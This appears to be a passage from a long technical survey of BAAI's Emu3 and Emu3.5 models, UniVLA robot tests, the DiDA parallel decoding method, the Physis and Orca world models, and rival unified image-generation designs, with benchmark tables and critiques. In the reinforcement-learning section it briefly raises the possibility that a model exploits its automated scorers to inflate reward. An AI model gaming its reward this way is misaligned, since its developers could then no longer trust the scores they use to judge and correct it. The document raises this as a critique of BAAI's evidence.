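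Inserting a plug depends on friction, slight bending and millimetre errors, which simulators only approximate. UniVLA also works from 2D images, and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) argues that such models leave implicit the 3D geometry needed for contact-heavy tasks. UniVLA has no touch sensor in these tests, and its wrist-camera image is only 100 tokens.

In CALVIN's harder version, models are trained on environments A to C and tested on D to see how they handle an unfamiliar setting. UniVLA's score fell only from 4.63 to 4.41 on this version. That is encouraging, but D is another version of the same tabletop with the same arm. The list of training videos also doesn't show whether the CALVIN clips came from D. If they did, the model had already learned what D looks like.

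### Tests on real robots

Wang and colleagues trained UniVLA for a real two-armed robot, the AgileX Cobot Magic. They collected about 4,200 demonstrations of eight tasks, including folding clothes, pouring water and inserting a plug. The model received pictures from three cameras and predicted 20 movements at a time, each with 14 numbers for the two arms. They write that training on video from this robot helped substantially, but they give no success rates, so the experiment shows only that the method can be connected to a real robot.

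Chen and colleagues provide the better evidence. They tested UD-VLA, UniVLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1 on a physical robot that had to stack bowls, put blocks in a box and flip towers, with 200 demonstrations for each kind of task and 30 trials per model. UD-VLA succeeded more than 80% of the time and beat both other models on every task. UniVLA did worse with objects and backgrounds that were not in the demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fact that it does not generate an image of the result before acting. With 30 trials, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the team was testing its own model. Still, UniVLA nearly matched UD-VLA in simulation but not on the physical robot.

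## Emu3.5 and BAAI's later models

BAAI released Emu3.5 in October 2025, a year after Emu3. The new model has 34.1 billion parameters, four times as many as Emu3, and it scores much higher on both image benchmarks for which BAAI reports the two models side by side. It is the best available evidence on whether Emu3's method keeps improving with scale. It is not a clean test, because BAAI changed nearly everything else at the same time:

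| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.5 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Starting weights | random | Qwen3 |
| Pre-training tokens | not disclosed | about 13 trillion |
| Longest sequence | 131,072 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Codebook entries | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Tokens for a 512×512 image | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Main video data | short continuous clips | keyframes with transcripts |
| Last stage of training for images | preference pairs (DPO) | reinforcement learning |
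| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.60 | 88.26 |

Emu3 scored 0.66 on GenEval using prompts expanded by GPT-4V, while BAAI lists no prompt settings alongside Emu3.5's score of 0.86. The gain on DPG-Bench is easier to interpret because that benchmark's prompts are already long. Emu3.5 scored 88.26, higher than every diffusion model in the Emu3 preprint's DPG-Bench table.

BAAI trained Emu3.5 at only one size, so it could not fit a scaling law. *Emu3.5* instead concludes that more compute brings better generalisation because loss fell steadily during the first stage of pre-training on nine held-out datasets, three of them built from outside benchmarks. But this is a single run improving over time, as nearly all successful training runs do. The Fluid experiments also showed that a token-based model's loss can keep falling after its pictures have stopped improving.

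Pre-training Emu3.5 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is more than 100 times the compute of the largest runs in the Transfusion experiment. The method still trained stably at that scale and produced a competitive model, which had been uncertain in 2024.

### A head start from Qwen3

Emu3.5 started from the weights of Alibaba's language model Qwen3, which gave it the vocabulary, facts and reasoning that Emu3 seems to have lacked.

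The switch to Qwen3 weakens the strongest reading of BAAI's original claim, that one model can learn everything from scratch on mixed tokens. It doesn't contradict the claim about the method, because Qwen3 is also a next-token model and the switch added no image encoder. But Emu3 and Emu3.5 are now hard to compare, because some of the improvement that looks like the effect of scale probably comes from Alibaba's text training.

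Other models also helped to make the training data. As with Emu3, these included a model with an image encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, which rewrote the captions for a collection of about 500 million images and 30 million video clips. This time, BAAI also trained on pictures from open text-to-image diffusion models.

### 790 years of video

The largest change is in how the model learns from video. BAAI collected about 63 million videos on subjects such as education, cooking, travel, sport and gaming. They average 6.5 minutes each and total about 790 years of footage. This material made up 55% of the training mix in both stages.

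BAAI used software to split each video into scenes and keep only the middle frame of a short scene, or frames at regular intervals from a long one. These keyframes average about one every 3.7 seconds. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed the soundtrack with a timestamp for each word, and BAAI merged the frames and words in chronological order.

A cooking video might become a picture of whole onions, the words "now chop these finely", a picture of chopped onions, and the words "and into the pan". To predict the second picture, the model has to use the first picture and the spoken instruction. The narration serves as the caption, and BAAI added no others in the first stage. In the second stage, which used about a quarter of the tokens, it added summaries and detailed captions from other models and filtered out blurred or repetitive frames. It had already removed most videos that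 only show somebody talking to the camera.

Keyframes let Emu3.5 cover far more time than Emu3. Emu3's context of 131,072 tokens held five seconds of video. Emu3.5's context is a quarter as long, but it holds about 30 keyframes at 512×512, which span just under two minutes.

Keyframes leave out much of the motion in a video. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so a typical keyframe sequence shows it on the table and then in pieces on the floor. The model can learn that falling glasses break, but the keyframes show very little of how they fall.

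### Fewer tokens per picture

Each image token in Emu3.5 covers a 16×16 block of pixels, instead of 8×8 in Emu3. The larger codebook, with 131,072 entries, only slightly offsets the drop in the number of tokens. Each token takes 17 bits, so a 512×512 picture takes 17,408 bits, compared with 61,440 in Emu3.

BAAI says its newer tokenizer reconstructs images better than Emu3's, but Xu and colleagues measured lower pixel accuracy. BAAI's own table compares the tokenizer only with others that use 16×16 blocks, where it does well. With its standard decoder, 41.5% of the words in the test pictures remained legible, compared with 29.3% for the next best.

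### Reinforcement learning with combined rewards

After pre-training, BAAI fine-tuned the model on about 150 billion tokens of examples, ranging from picture editing to illustrated stories. It then used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every prompt the model generates eight outputs, and each output's reward r counts only relative to the others in its group:

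advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for a shop sign reading "FRESH BREAD". Seven of the eight pictures misspell the sign and score 5, and one spells it correctly and scores 9. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation about 1.3, so the correct picture gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct picture and slightly lowers the probability of those in the others.

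The scores came mostly from other models, whereas Emu3's DPO had used ratings from people. Some scores applied to every task, such as those for how well a picture matched its text and how attractive it looked. For specific tasks, text-recognition software checked lettering, and face recognition checked whether an edited portrait still showed the same person. BAAI converted all the scores to a 1-to-10 scale before combining them.

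During this training, the average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1. BAAI says that using many rewards naturally keeps the model from exploiting any one of them. That is plausible, since a picture that gets an undeserved high score for beauty may still fail the spelling check. But the rising reward doesn't show that this happened, because the reward also rises when a model exploits its scorers. An independent measure, such as human ratings before and after training, would have been more convincing.

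### Discrete Diffusion Adaptation

Emu3.5 uses 4,096 tokens for a 1024×1024 picture, and generating them one at a time took 512 seconds in BAAI's test with basic software. To speed this up, BAAI trained the finished model a little further so that it could restore all of a picture's tokens in parallel, a method it calls Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA).

Training works as follows:

1. BAAI prepares sequences of text and pictures, many of them generated by Emu3.5 itself.
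2. Software adds a second copy of every picture and corrupts its tokens.
3. The transformer learns to recover the original tokens of the corrupted copy. Each corrupted token can draw on the clean text and pictures that come earlier in the sequence, and on all the other corrupted tokens in its own picture, including those below it and to its right.
4. Clean tokens draw only on earlier clean tokens, as they always did.

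The last rule leaves text generation unchanged. It is also why each picture needs two copies. In an illustrated story, the third picture should depend on a clean version of the second, not a half-restored one. With both copies in the sequence, the model can train on restoring every picture in a story in a single pass.

When someone asks for a picture, the model writes any text one token at a time. At the start of the picture, the software fills all 4,096 image positions with noise, and the transformer refines the whole grid in several steps. It can therefore adjust the sky at the top of a picture to match a lake below it, which Emu3 could not do. The finished picture then serves as noise-free context for whatever the model generates next.

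BAAI measured the effect on speed and quality. GEdit-Bench is a test of picture editing, and FlagScale is BAAI's optimised software:

| Model | Picture size | Basic software | FlagScale | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 720×720 | 260 s | 68 s | 0.66 | 80.60 | – |
| Emu3.5, token by token | 1024×1024 | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.26 | 7.59 |
| Emu3.5 with DiDA | 1024×1024 | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.46 | 7.56 |

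BAAI advertises that DiDA makes the model about 20 times as fast. This compares the two versions on basic software, where DiDA cuts the time from 512 to 22 seconds, or 23 times. When both versions run on FlagScale, DiDA is 12 times as fast, which is the fairer figure for anyone deciding how to run the model.

Emu3.5 takes about four times as long per token as Emu3, in line with its size, but its larger patches mean that each picture needs fewer tokens. At Emu3's speed, a 1024×1024 picture with 8×8 patches would have needed 16,384 tokens and about 526 seconds, almost the same as Emu3.5's 512 seconds. The new tokenizer therefore offset the slowdown from the larger network, and the actual speedup came from DiDA.

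BAAI says DiDA does not reduce quality. The GenEval score is unchanged and the GEdit-Bench score almost unchanged, but the DPG-Bench score fell by 0.8 points, nearly as much as DPO had added to Emu3's score. BAAI gives no DiDA results for lettering, where I would expect the greatest loss of quality, because two neighbouring letters that the model restores in the same step can each be plausible and still not spell a word.

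Outsiders can't yet check any of this because, as of August 2026, BAAI's model card for *Emu3.5* still listed the DiDA weights as planned. The released models generate one token at a time and may take several minutes per picture, according to the card. An update in November 2025 made them four to five times as fast without DiDA.

### Pictures, lettering and edits

BAAI no longer compared its model with SDXL. Its main rival this time was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, a leading commercial system of the same year. The table also shows the best-scoring rival on each test:

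| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG, English prompts | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.550 (Gemini) |
| OneIG, Chinese prompts | 0.529 | 0.405 | 0.548 (Qwen-Image) |
| LongText, English | 0.976 | 0.869 | 0.956 (GPT-Image-1) |
| LongText, Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 | 0.946 (Qwen-Image) |
| CVTG-2K, words correct | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.857 (GPT-Image-1) |
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.35 (Qwen-Image-Edit-2509) |
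| GEdit-Bench | 7.59 | 7.10 | 7.56 (Qwen-Image-Edit) |
| OmniContext | 8.82 | 7.84 | 8.80 (GPT-4o) |
| ICE-Bench | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.631 (Gemini) |

(For Gemini on Chinese prompts, BAAI prints an overall score of 0.337, but the five scores in that row average 0.405. The ranking of Emu3.5 stays the same.)

Emu3.5's clearest success is in drawing text. On CVTG-2K, where models generate pictures with two to five separate pieces of English text, it got 91% of the words right. Yue and colleagues had found Emu3 the worst at drawing text of the token-based models they tested. The tokenizer can't explain the improvement, since Emu3.5's stores fewer bits per picture than Emu3's. BAAI added examples of text in pictures to the training data and rewarded correct spelling. The reward also trained Emu3.5 on something very close to what these tests measure.

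Text rendering also accounts for Emu3.5's lead over Gemini on OneIG with English prompts. The benchmark averages five scores. Emu3.5 scored 0.994 for text and Gemini scored 0.894, but Gemini averaged slightly higher on the other four, at 0.464 to 0.456.

One of those four is diversity, which measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ from one another. Emu3.5 scored 0.151, tied with GPT-Image-1 for the lowest of the 15 models. Someone who asks for four versions of a logo may get four that look similar. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, since it concentrates probability on the outputs that scored best. High diversity isn't always good, since the most diverse model, Janus-Pro at 0.365, was also the worst at matching the prompt.

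Emu3.5 can edit pictures, which Emu3's released versions could not do. GPT-4.1 judged ImgEdit and OmniContext, and GPT-4o judged GEdit-Bench. Emu3.5's leads over the best rival are small on all four editing and reference tests. Its 0.03 lead on the 606 examples in GEdit-Bench could easily be due to chance, and the DiDA version only ties with Qwen-Image-Edit. On ICE-Bench, which covers 31 tasks, Emu3.5 came first overall but trailed Gemini at drawing a given face, copying a style and swapping faces.

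Together, these scores put Emu3.5 among the best image models of late 2025. Emu3 did not rank as highly in 2024, when several diffusion models outscored it in BAAI's own tables.

### Stories, instructions and robot plans

BAAI trained Emu3.5 on video to teach it to produce long sequences that mix pictures and text. The four kinds it tested include visual narratives, which are illustrated stories, and visual guidance, which uses a picture for every step to answer a question such as how to plant kale from seed. In a third kind, world exploration, a user gives instructions to move through an imagined place, and the model draws each new view.

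The fourth, embodied manipulation, breaks a robot's job into stages. For folding a T-shirt, the model writes an instruction for the first fold, draws the shirt as it should look afterwards, then does the same for the next fold. It outputs no motor commands, so another system would have to carry out the plan.

ChatGPT compared the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Where the two shares below don't add up to 100%, the rest were ties:

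| Task | Gemini preferred | Emu3.5 preferred | Emu3.5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot plans (embodied manipulation) | 30.5% | 67.1% | 36.6 |
| Exploring imagined places | 34.5% | 65.5% | 31.0 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 39.0% | 51.5% | 12.5 |
| Illustrated stories | 40.5% | 49.2% | 8.7 |

The robot test had 331 examples, enough to rule out chance as the reason for a lead of that size. But BAAI chose the tasks and wrote the criteria, and it had trained Emu3.5 on hundreds of thousands of examples in the same formats. About a third of the robot examples came from the validation part of BAAI's own data. Most of the others were altered versions, with new lighting, objects or backgrounds, and only 10 were new photographs. Gemini is a general image model and presumably had no such training.

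Another weak point is the use of ChatGPT as the judge, since it used a few still pictures to assess, among other things, whether a sequence obeyed physical laws. BAAI lists the evaluation of these abilities as a limitation and wants systematic benchmarks with human ratings.

### What is missing from the results

BAAI trained Emu3.5 on 3.7 million questions and answers about images but reports no visual question-answering benchmark scores for it, compared with fifteen for Emu3. Half of the original claim for Emu3 was that one next-token model could match specialised systems at interpreting images, and the larger Emu3.5 adds no measured evidence for this. Emu3.5 may still interpret images well, because its training started from Qwen3, which should have helped a good deal.

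There are also no video benchmark scores, although video was the main source of training data, and no ratings by a human panel.

BAAI released two versions of Emu3.5, although its paper describes a single model. It recommends one of them, Emu3.5-Image, for generating and editing single pictures. The general version can do those tasks too, so the split is less sharp than Emu3's.

### How far diffusion has returned

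BAAI presented Emu3 as a way to avoid diffusion. Emu3.5 reintroduces diffusion in three places, some of which matter more to the original argument than others.

The image decoder matters least, because the transformer has already determined what the picture contains. BAAI offers a diffusion network, built from Stable Diffusion 3.5, as an optional replacement for the ordinary decoder that turns tokens into pixels. It doubles the resolution, so 4,096 tokens can produce a picture about 2,000 pixels wide. With the same tokens, it also raises the share of legible words from 41.5% to 51.1% by filling in plausible detail.

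DiDA goes further by changing how the transformer itself makes a picture. BAAI calls Emu3.5 the first autoregressive model to rival closed diffusion models in both speed and quality. But the speed comes from DiDA, and the model isn't autoregressive when it uses DiDA to draw a picture. BAAI has in effect conceded that critics of token-by-token generation were right about its speed.

Emu3 generated video by predicting the tokens of every group of four frames. Emu3.5's transformer predicts only keyframes, and a separate diffusion network based on Wan2.2, an open video model, generates the frames between them. If two keyframes are five seconds apart in a video with 24 frames a second, the diffusion network generates the 119 frames in between, and so determines details of motion such as how a boat rocks or a shirt falls.

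There is a good case that Emu3.5 is still basically a next-token prediction model, with diffusion added to make generation faster. Fine-tuning used next-token prediction, as did all of the pre-training, which gave vision tokens half weight as in Emu3. Reinforcement learning also worked on outputs generated token by token. DiDA needed only a few billion more tokens, well under 0.1% of the total. Without DiDA, the model's scores are the same or slightly better, so its image quality doesn't depend on parallel decoding.

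I find that convincing for still pictures but much less so for video, where the diffusion network adds motion that the transformer never learned to predict in detail.

### June 2026: predicting the next physical state

On 12 June 2026, at its annual conference in Beijing, BAAI announced Physis-v0.1, meant as a general base for applications in the physical world, and RoboBrain Orca, meant as the "brain" of a robot. BAAI does not describe either model as a next-token predictor. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, told the conference that AI is moving from predicting the next token to predicting the next physical state.

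Wang's standard example is a sealed bottle of water and a full cup of coffee at the edge of a table (贾, 2026, *智源研究院院长王仲远*). People know that if the two fall, the bottle will land with a thud and the coffee will go everywhere. Wang argues that robots must be able to predict such consequences, and that current models don't do so reliably.

#### What BAAI now means by a world model

BAAI had called Emu3 and Emu3.5 world models. In 2026 Wang set a stricter standard, which 邱 (2026), in *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*, sets out as four requirements:

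- Physical correctness: light, gravity, fluids and moving objects behave as they do in reality.
- Traceable causes: the model knows what an action will lead to, such as dropping a cup with or without a lid.
- Consistency over time: if the camera turns away from a clock and returns 20 seconds later, the clock has moved on 20 seconds.
- Generality: one model can serve robots, industrial simulation and scientific research.

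Wang says that a video generator is not a world model by this standard. It can produce a herd of flying pigs, and a robot that used one as its brain might conclude that it was Iron Man.

Wang sorts existing approaches into four groups by what they predict. Language-centred models describe the next state in words, and he puts most current robot controllers in this group. Pixel-centred models such as OpenAI's Sora predict video. A third group reconstructs 3D space. The fourth, which includes Yann LeCun's JEPA models, predicts a compressed description of what a camera will see instead of the pixels. BAAI wants to combine the first and fourth approaches.

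Emu3 doesn't fit the new definition well. It predicts image tokens that stand for small patches of pixels, and its released versions don't take actions into account. In an interview with 董 (2026), *对话智源王仲远*, Wang acknowledges that the first Emu models combined only text, images and video, without sound or action.

#### Physis-v0.1

*从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态” 智源研究院发布全球首个通用世界基座模型*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, has the best description of the design. An encoder converts video, depth measurements, 3D point clouds and readings from touch and force sensors into one shared internal representation, a "physical latent space". The model then predicts how that representation will change. BAAI says the model can reason over long periods in more than fifty complex physical scenarios.

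Predicting a compressed state instead of image tokens makes sense because a loss over image tokens can give little weight to small but important details. In Emu3.5, a 512×512 picture of a kitchen takes 1,024 tokens, and the hands of the wall clock might take up two of them. A model that predicts the tiles and cupboards perfectly but gets the time wrong will have a very low loss. If the state records the time and leaves out the pattern on the tiles, the same mistake raises the loss much more.

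A model that learns the description and the prediction together can make the task trivial by describing every scene the same way, so developers need extra constraints to prevent this. Errors in a latent state are also harder to spot than errors in a picture, because nobody can look at a latent state directly.

Wang showed journalists selected examples of refraction, long memory and a clock that kept the right time while out of view. 证券时报 reports no model size, training data or benchmark scores. Wang says the model is at a very early stage, hence the version number 0.1.

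Much of the work comes from new people. BAAI formally started the project in early 2026 and made Chen Boyuan, then 22, head of a new centre for such models. According to 虎嗅's *这个00后凭什么拿到高瓴们的1亿美元* (2026), Chen also runs a startup under the English name Physis, which was about to complete a funding round of more than 100 million dollars in July. The people making public claims about Physis therefore have a commercial as well as a scientific interest in it.

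#### RoboBrain Orca

Orca applies the same idea to robots. According to 界面新闻's *专访智源王仲远* (2026), it represents all its inputs in one form, infers causes and effects, and decodes the result into different outputs. From one internal state, it produces reasoning in words, a prediction of what the robot will see, and a decision about what to do.

In the design Wang describes to 邱, separate decoders produce language, actions and images from a shared latent space, so a robot could generate a movement without also generating an image. UniVLA, the robot controller built on Emu3, instead writes action tokens into the same sequence as its text and image tokens. It can also act without first generating an image, but only because its developers trained it to do so.

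BAAI trained Orca on a large amount of first-person interaction data and wants it to work for long periods in warehouses and hotels. 沈 (2026), in *第八届北京智源大会召开*, calls the release Orca-v0 and gives no success rates. 雷峰网's conference report, *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), describes Orca as still in development. There are no Orca results yet to compare with UniVLA's scores on CALVIN or LIBERO.

### A continuation or a replacement?

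Wang describes the new models to 董 as both a continuation of Emu and a new extension. By his account, BAAI moved on because it had largely worked out the multimodal approach by early 2026 and was leaving the rest to industry.

The slogan exaggerates the break. Predicting the next token and predicting the next state are not opposites, because a state can consist of tokens. If a state s is made up of tokens x₁ to x_K, then

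p(next s | past states, action) = p(x₁ | past, action) · p(x₂ | x₁, past, action) · … · p(x_K | x₁, …, x_{K−1}, past, action)

and a next-token model can learn every factor on the right. BAAI used this idea itself in 2025, when it described Emu3.5 as a model that predicts the next state and trained it to predict the next token. UniVLA's video training did much the same for robots.

Physis differs from Emu3 in what it predicts. Emu3 predicts visual tokens that can be converted back into pixels, whereas Physis predicts latent states rather than pixels or frames. It is unclear whether these states are discrete tokens or continuous vectors, and so whether Physis still uses a training loss like Emu3's. If they are continuous, Physis is closer to LeCun's approach than to Emu3.

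That is a real shift in BAAI's view of how to reach general intelligence. It has less bearing on images and text, where BAAI has not withdrawn its claims for Emu3.5. Wang also presents the latent space as a bet, telling 界面新闻 that it might be right or wrong and that the results should show which within about two years.

BAAI still uses next-token prediction in other work. At the same conference, it released Brainμ 1.0, which, according to 雷峰网, turns brain recordings from humans, macaques and mice into tokens and extends the Emu3 approach to neuroscience.

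## Which designs other laboratories chose in 2025 and 2026

Few developers adopted Emu3's full design. Most of the best-known open image models of 2025 and 2026 kept next-token prediction for text but used diffusion for images. A smaller group of developers, including DeepSeek, Meituan and Kuaishou, published models that use discrete image tokens.

These choices show what worked for teams with large budgets and the freedom to choose, but they also reflect which models each team already had. According to *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, attaching a diffusion model to a language model makes good use of existing pretrained parts. *Argus-Unified* (2026) also aims to reuse existing models, but it uses an autoregressive design because a separately trained diffusion model makes it harder to reuse what pretrained vision-language models have learned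 about images. It reports much lower training costs. Two companies could therefore agree about which method is better and still choose differently, because one had a good diffusion model and the other a good vision-language model.

### How the designs differ

The developers of the following models have all described how they work:

| Design | How it generates text | How it generates images | Examples |
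|---|---|---|---|
| Purely autoregressive | one token at a time | one discrete token at a time | Emu3, Janus-Pro (DeepSeek) |
| Autoregressive with a diffusion head | one token at a time | one continuous vector at a time, each by a small diffusion network | NextStep-1 (StepFun) |
| Language model followed by a diffusion model | one token at a time | whole picture at once, in a separate network | Qwen-Image (Alibaba) |
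| Text and diffusion in one transformer | one token at a time | whole picture at once, in the same network | Bagel (ByteDance), HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent), Rho-1 (Reka) |
| Discrete diffusion | many tokens at once | many tokens at once | Muddit, UniDisc, MMaDA |
| Continuous throughout | blocks of eight tokens, each restored from noise | whole picture at once | MF-1 (Huazhong University of Science and Technology and others) |

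Researchers don't agree on the labels. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) classifies Bagel as a diffusion model, while *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classifies it as a mixture of autoregression and diffusion. Show-o writes text token by token and restores masked image tokens in parallel. The first of these papers calls it a diffusion model, *Cheers* (2026) calls it a hybrid, and Tao and colleagues call it "fully discrete" and put it in the same group as Emu3.

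The word "autoregressive" is an especially unreliable guide to how a model generates images. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an "autoregressive framework", but the model produces them by diffusion. Counting every model described as autoregressive would therefore overstate the popularity of Emu3's method.

### Image tokens, one at a time

DeepSeek released Janus-Pro, the best-known relative of Emu3, in January 2025. Like Emu3, it generates images as discrete tokens, but it interprets images using continuous features from a SigLIP encoder. The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) describes this as decoupling the two kinds of visual encoding.

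DeepSeek thus accepted BAAI's argument that a language model can generate images as tokens, but not its argument that the same tokens are good enough for understanding them. The separate encoder also let DeepSeek use a coarse tokenizer for generation without making the model worse at reading small print. Janus-Pro's images are smaller than Emu3's but much faster to generate, because a 384×384 image takes 576 tokens, while Emu3's 720×720 images take 8,100.

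### Diffusion after the language model

NextStep-1, from the Chinese company StepFun, stays close to autoregression but does not use a codebook. A 14-billion-parameter transformer processes a picture piece by piece, and a 157-million-parameter flow-matching network turns its output at each position into a continuous vector. That vector becomes part of the context for the next one. Fan and colleagues tested this idea in Fluid, and NextStep-1 applies it at a larger scale in a model that also writes text. The design avoids rounding vectors to codebook entries, but it still needs one step per piece.

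Qwen-Image separates the two jobs completely. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* describes the process:

1. A vision-language model processes the user's prompt.
2. The software takes the model's internal vectors instead of letting it write an answer.
3. A small network converts these vectors to the size that the image generator expects.
4. A diffusion transformer starts from noise and denoises the whole picture, guided by the vectors.

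The language model never predicts any part of the picture. This design resembles the one BAAI used for Emu and Emu2 and then criticised in the Emu3 preprint. Separating the two models lets Alibaba improve or replace either one without retraining the other, but the image generator has only the information in the vectors to work from.

### Text and diffusion in one transformer

Bagel integrates text and image generation more closely. It has one set of transformer weights for understanding and a second, equally large set for generation, but attention at every layer runs over the tokens of both, so an image patch can attend directly to any word in the conversation.

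The American company Reka released a research preview of a similar design on 5 October 2026. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a 19-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, video and robot actions. It makes a picture as follows:

1. Text and finished pictures pass through an "understanding stream", and the model stores the resulting keys and values.
2. Noise for the new picture passes through a separate "generation stream". In each block, attention connects this stream to everything stored so far.
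3. A diffusion head predicts how to get from the noise to a clean picture, and the model repeats the step. A version that Reka trained to need fewer steps takes eight.
4. A decoder converts the result to pixels, and the picture joins the stored context.

Emu3 needs thousands of steps for one picture, though each of Rho-1's eight passes covers the whole picture and so involves far more work.

In Reka's demonstration, a user asks Rho-1 for a picture of a lighthouse, has it draw a box around the lighthouse, turn the picture into a drone shot and add a snowstorm, and then asks how the two videos differ. Rho-1 does all of this with one network in a single conversation, which the released versions of Emu3 cannot do. Reka chose the example, so it shows what Rho-1 can do but not how reliably.

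Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch, using next-token prediction for text and diffusion for pictures. This matters for BAAI's argument because Reka wasn't building on an existing language model, whereas a company that adds diffusion to one may only be saving money. Rho-1 also shows that a unified model can use more than one method.

#### Shared attention, separate weights

Emu3 uses nearly all of its weights for both text and images. Newer designs tend to share attention between the two but use separate weights for much of the rest of the model. Bagel and Rho-1 have this separation built in, while HunyuanImage 3.0, a mixture-of-experts model, developed a similar one during training. Tencent's researchers recorded which experts were active for 1,000 image prompts and found that the experts had increasingly specialised in either text or images.

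Tao and colleagues trained versions of their model in which text and images either shared the feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, or had separate ones. The versions had the same number of parameters, and text and images shared attention weights in all of them. After 50 billion training tokens, the version with separate layers scored 47.9 on image captioning (CIDEr), against 42.0 for the fully shared version. Its text perplexity was 27.4, against 28.4 (lower is better). The fully shared version scored slightly higher on GenEval, 0.237 against 0.226. Tao and colleagues' model uses continuous vectors, so separate layers might help less in a model like Emu3, where everything is a discrete token.

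### Discrete diffusion for all media

Discrete diffusion models represent images as tokens, as Emu3 does, but don't generate them in left-to-right order. A model like Muddit generates an image by filling in masked image tokens based on the caption, and writes a caption by filling in masked text tokens based on the image. It uses the same network and loss for both tasks, so its design is as uniform as BAAI's.

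Parallel decoding can produce good results but doesn't guarantee them. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, Muddit scored 0.61 on GenEval with only 1 billion parameters, above Emu3's 0.54 with the original prompts. UniDisc, with 1.4 billion, scored 0.42.

Muddit is weaker at interpreting images. It scored 68.2 on VQAv2, seven points below Emu3, but only 28.4 on MMBench and 13.0 on SEED-Bench, where guessing would score about twice as high. Since Muddit can answer open questions about photographs, it probably scored below chance because it failed to produce answers in the required form. That failure may come from its training rather than from discrete diffusion.

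### Continuous vectors for text as well

In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered Multimodal Flow, the design by Tao and colleagues that beat a hybrid and a token-based model in their matched comparison. In its headline, *不做Token化，也不搞双系统！多模态模型有了第三条路* (2026), the outlet presented the design as a "third road" for multimodal models, with no tokenisation and no dual system.

Their model, MF-1, turns both text and images into continuous vectors. A frozen T5 encoder processes the text in blocks of eight tokens, and a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder turns each image into a grid of 16×16 vectors. The model generates these chunks in order, each conditioned on the earlier ones, much as in next-token prediction, except that each step produces a whole block of text or a whole picture. Within a chunk, the model works by flow matching. Training mixes the clean vectors x with random noise ε,

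z = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network estimates x from z and the earlier chunks. The estimate gives a direction of travel, (x̂ − z)/(1 − t), and the loss is its squared distance from the true direction, x − ε. Suppose one of the numbers in x is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. Then z is −0.1, and the true direction is 1.2. Moving at that rate for the remaining 0.75 of the path adds 0.9 and arrives at 0.8. To write a sentence, the model does this for each block of text in turn, and a separate decoder converts the vectors back into words.

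The design changes less than the headline suggests. It removes the image codebook and the separate training objective for text, but text still enters and leaves the system as tokens, and the model still predicts chunks in sequence.

MF-1 scored 0.82 on GenEval and 83.44 on DPG-Bench, compared with 0.54 and 80.60 for Emu3. Tao and colleagues trained a component with 1.6 billion parameters, a fifth of Emu3's size, and used only 150 billion tokens in pre-training. But those figures exclude the training of the encoders, and SigLIP 2 in particular had already learned a great deal about images. When the team replaced its features with raw pixels, the model did poorly at generating and captioning images.

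Other laboratories have also dropped the encoders. Xu and colleagues list two examples from 2026: SenseNova-U1, which works directly on pixels and text, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which feeds raw image patches and audio straight into the language model. Both designs fit BAAI's view that a model doesn't need a separately trained image encoder, but neither turns images into discrete tokens.

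### The closed systems

The leading commercial image generators are harder to classify. In March 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT and contrasted it with DALL-E, a diffusion model. This description is the strongest industrial support for BAAI's general approach, but it does not specify whether the image tokens are discrete or whether a diffusion decoder produces the final pixels.

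The evidence about the design of OpenAI's later models is mostly indirect. *A new top banana* (2026), a post on Duke University's site, attributes the success of GPT Image 2 to a GPT-5-series model that maps out the objects, plans the layout and checks the spelling before drawing starts. This is a commentator's account, not a disclosure by OpenAI. Even if it is right, planning in text would help any kind of image generator, and it also improved the pictures made by Bagel, which uses diffusion. The safeguards in OpenAI's safety card *ChatGPT Images 2.5* act on prompts and images and would fit any design.

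Google calls the image generation in its Gemini models "native", which indicates that the same system produces both text and images, but not whether it predicts the images token by token.

For video, the investment firm Activant Capital classifies Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance and Runway's Gen-4.5 as diffusion models, and xAI's Grok Imagine as autoregressive. But according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, xAI disclosed nothing about how it built Grok Imagine 1.0. Activant's classification of Grok Imagine is still a reasonable inference, because xAI had described its 2024 image generator, Aurora, as a network trained to predict the next token in mixed text and images. If Grok Imagine works this way, it is better evidence for autoregressive video than Emu3 is.

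### Image rankings in late 2026

Two large public rankings let people choose between pictures without knowing which model made them. Both turn the votes into Elo scores, as in chess. With a lead of d points, a model should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

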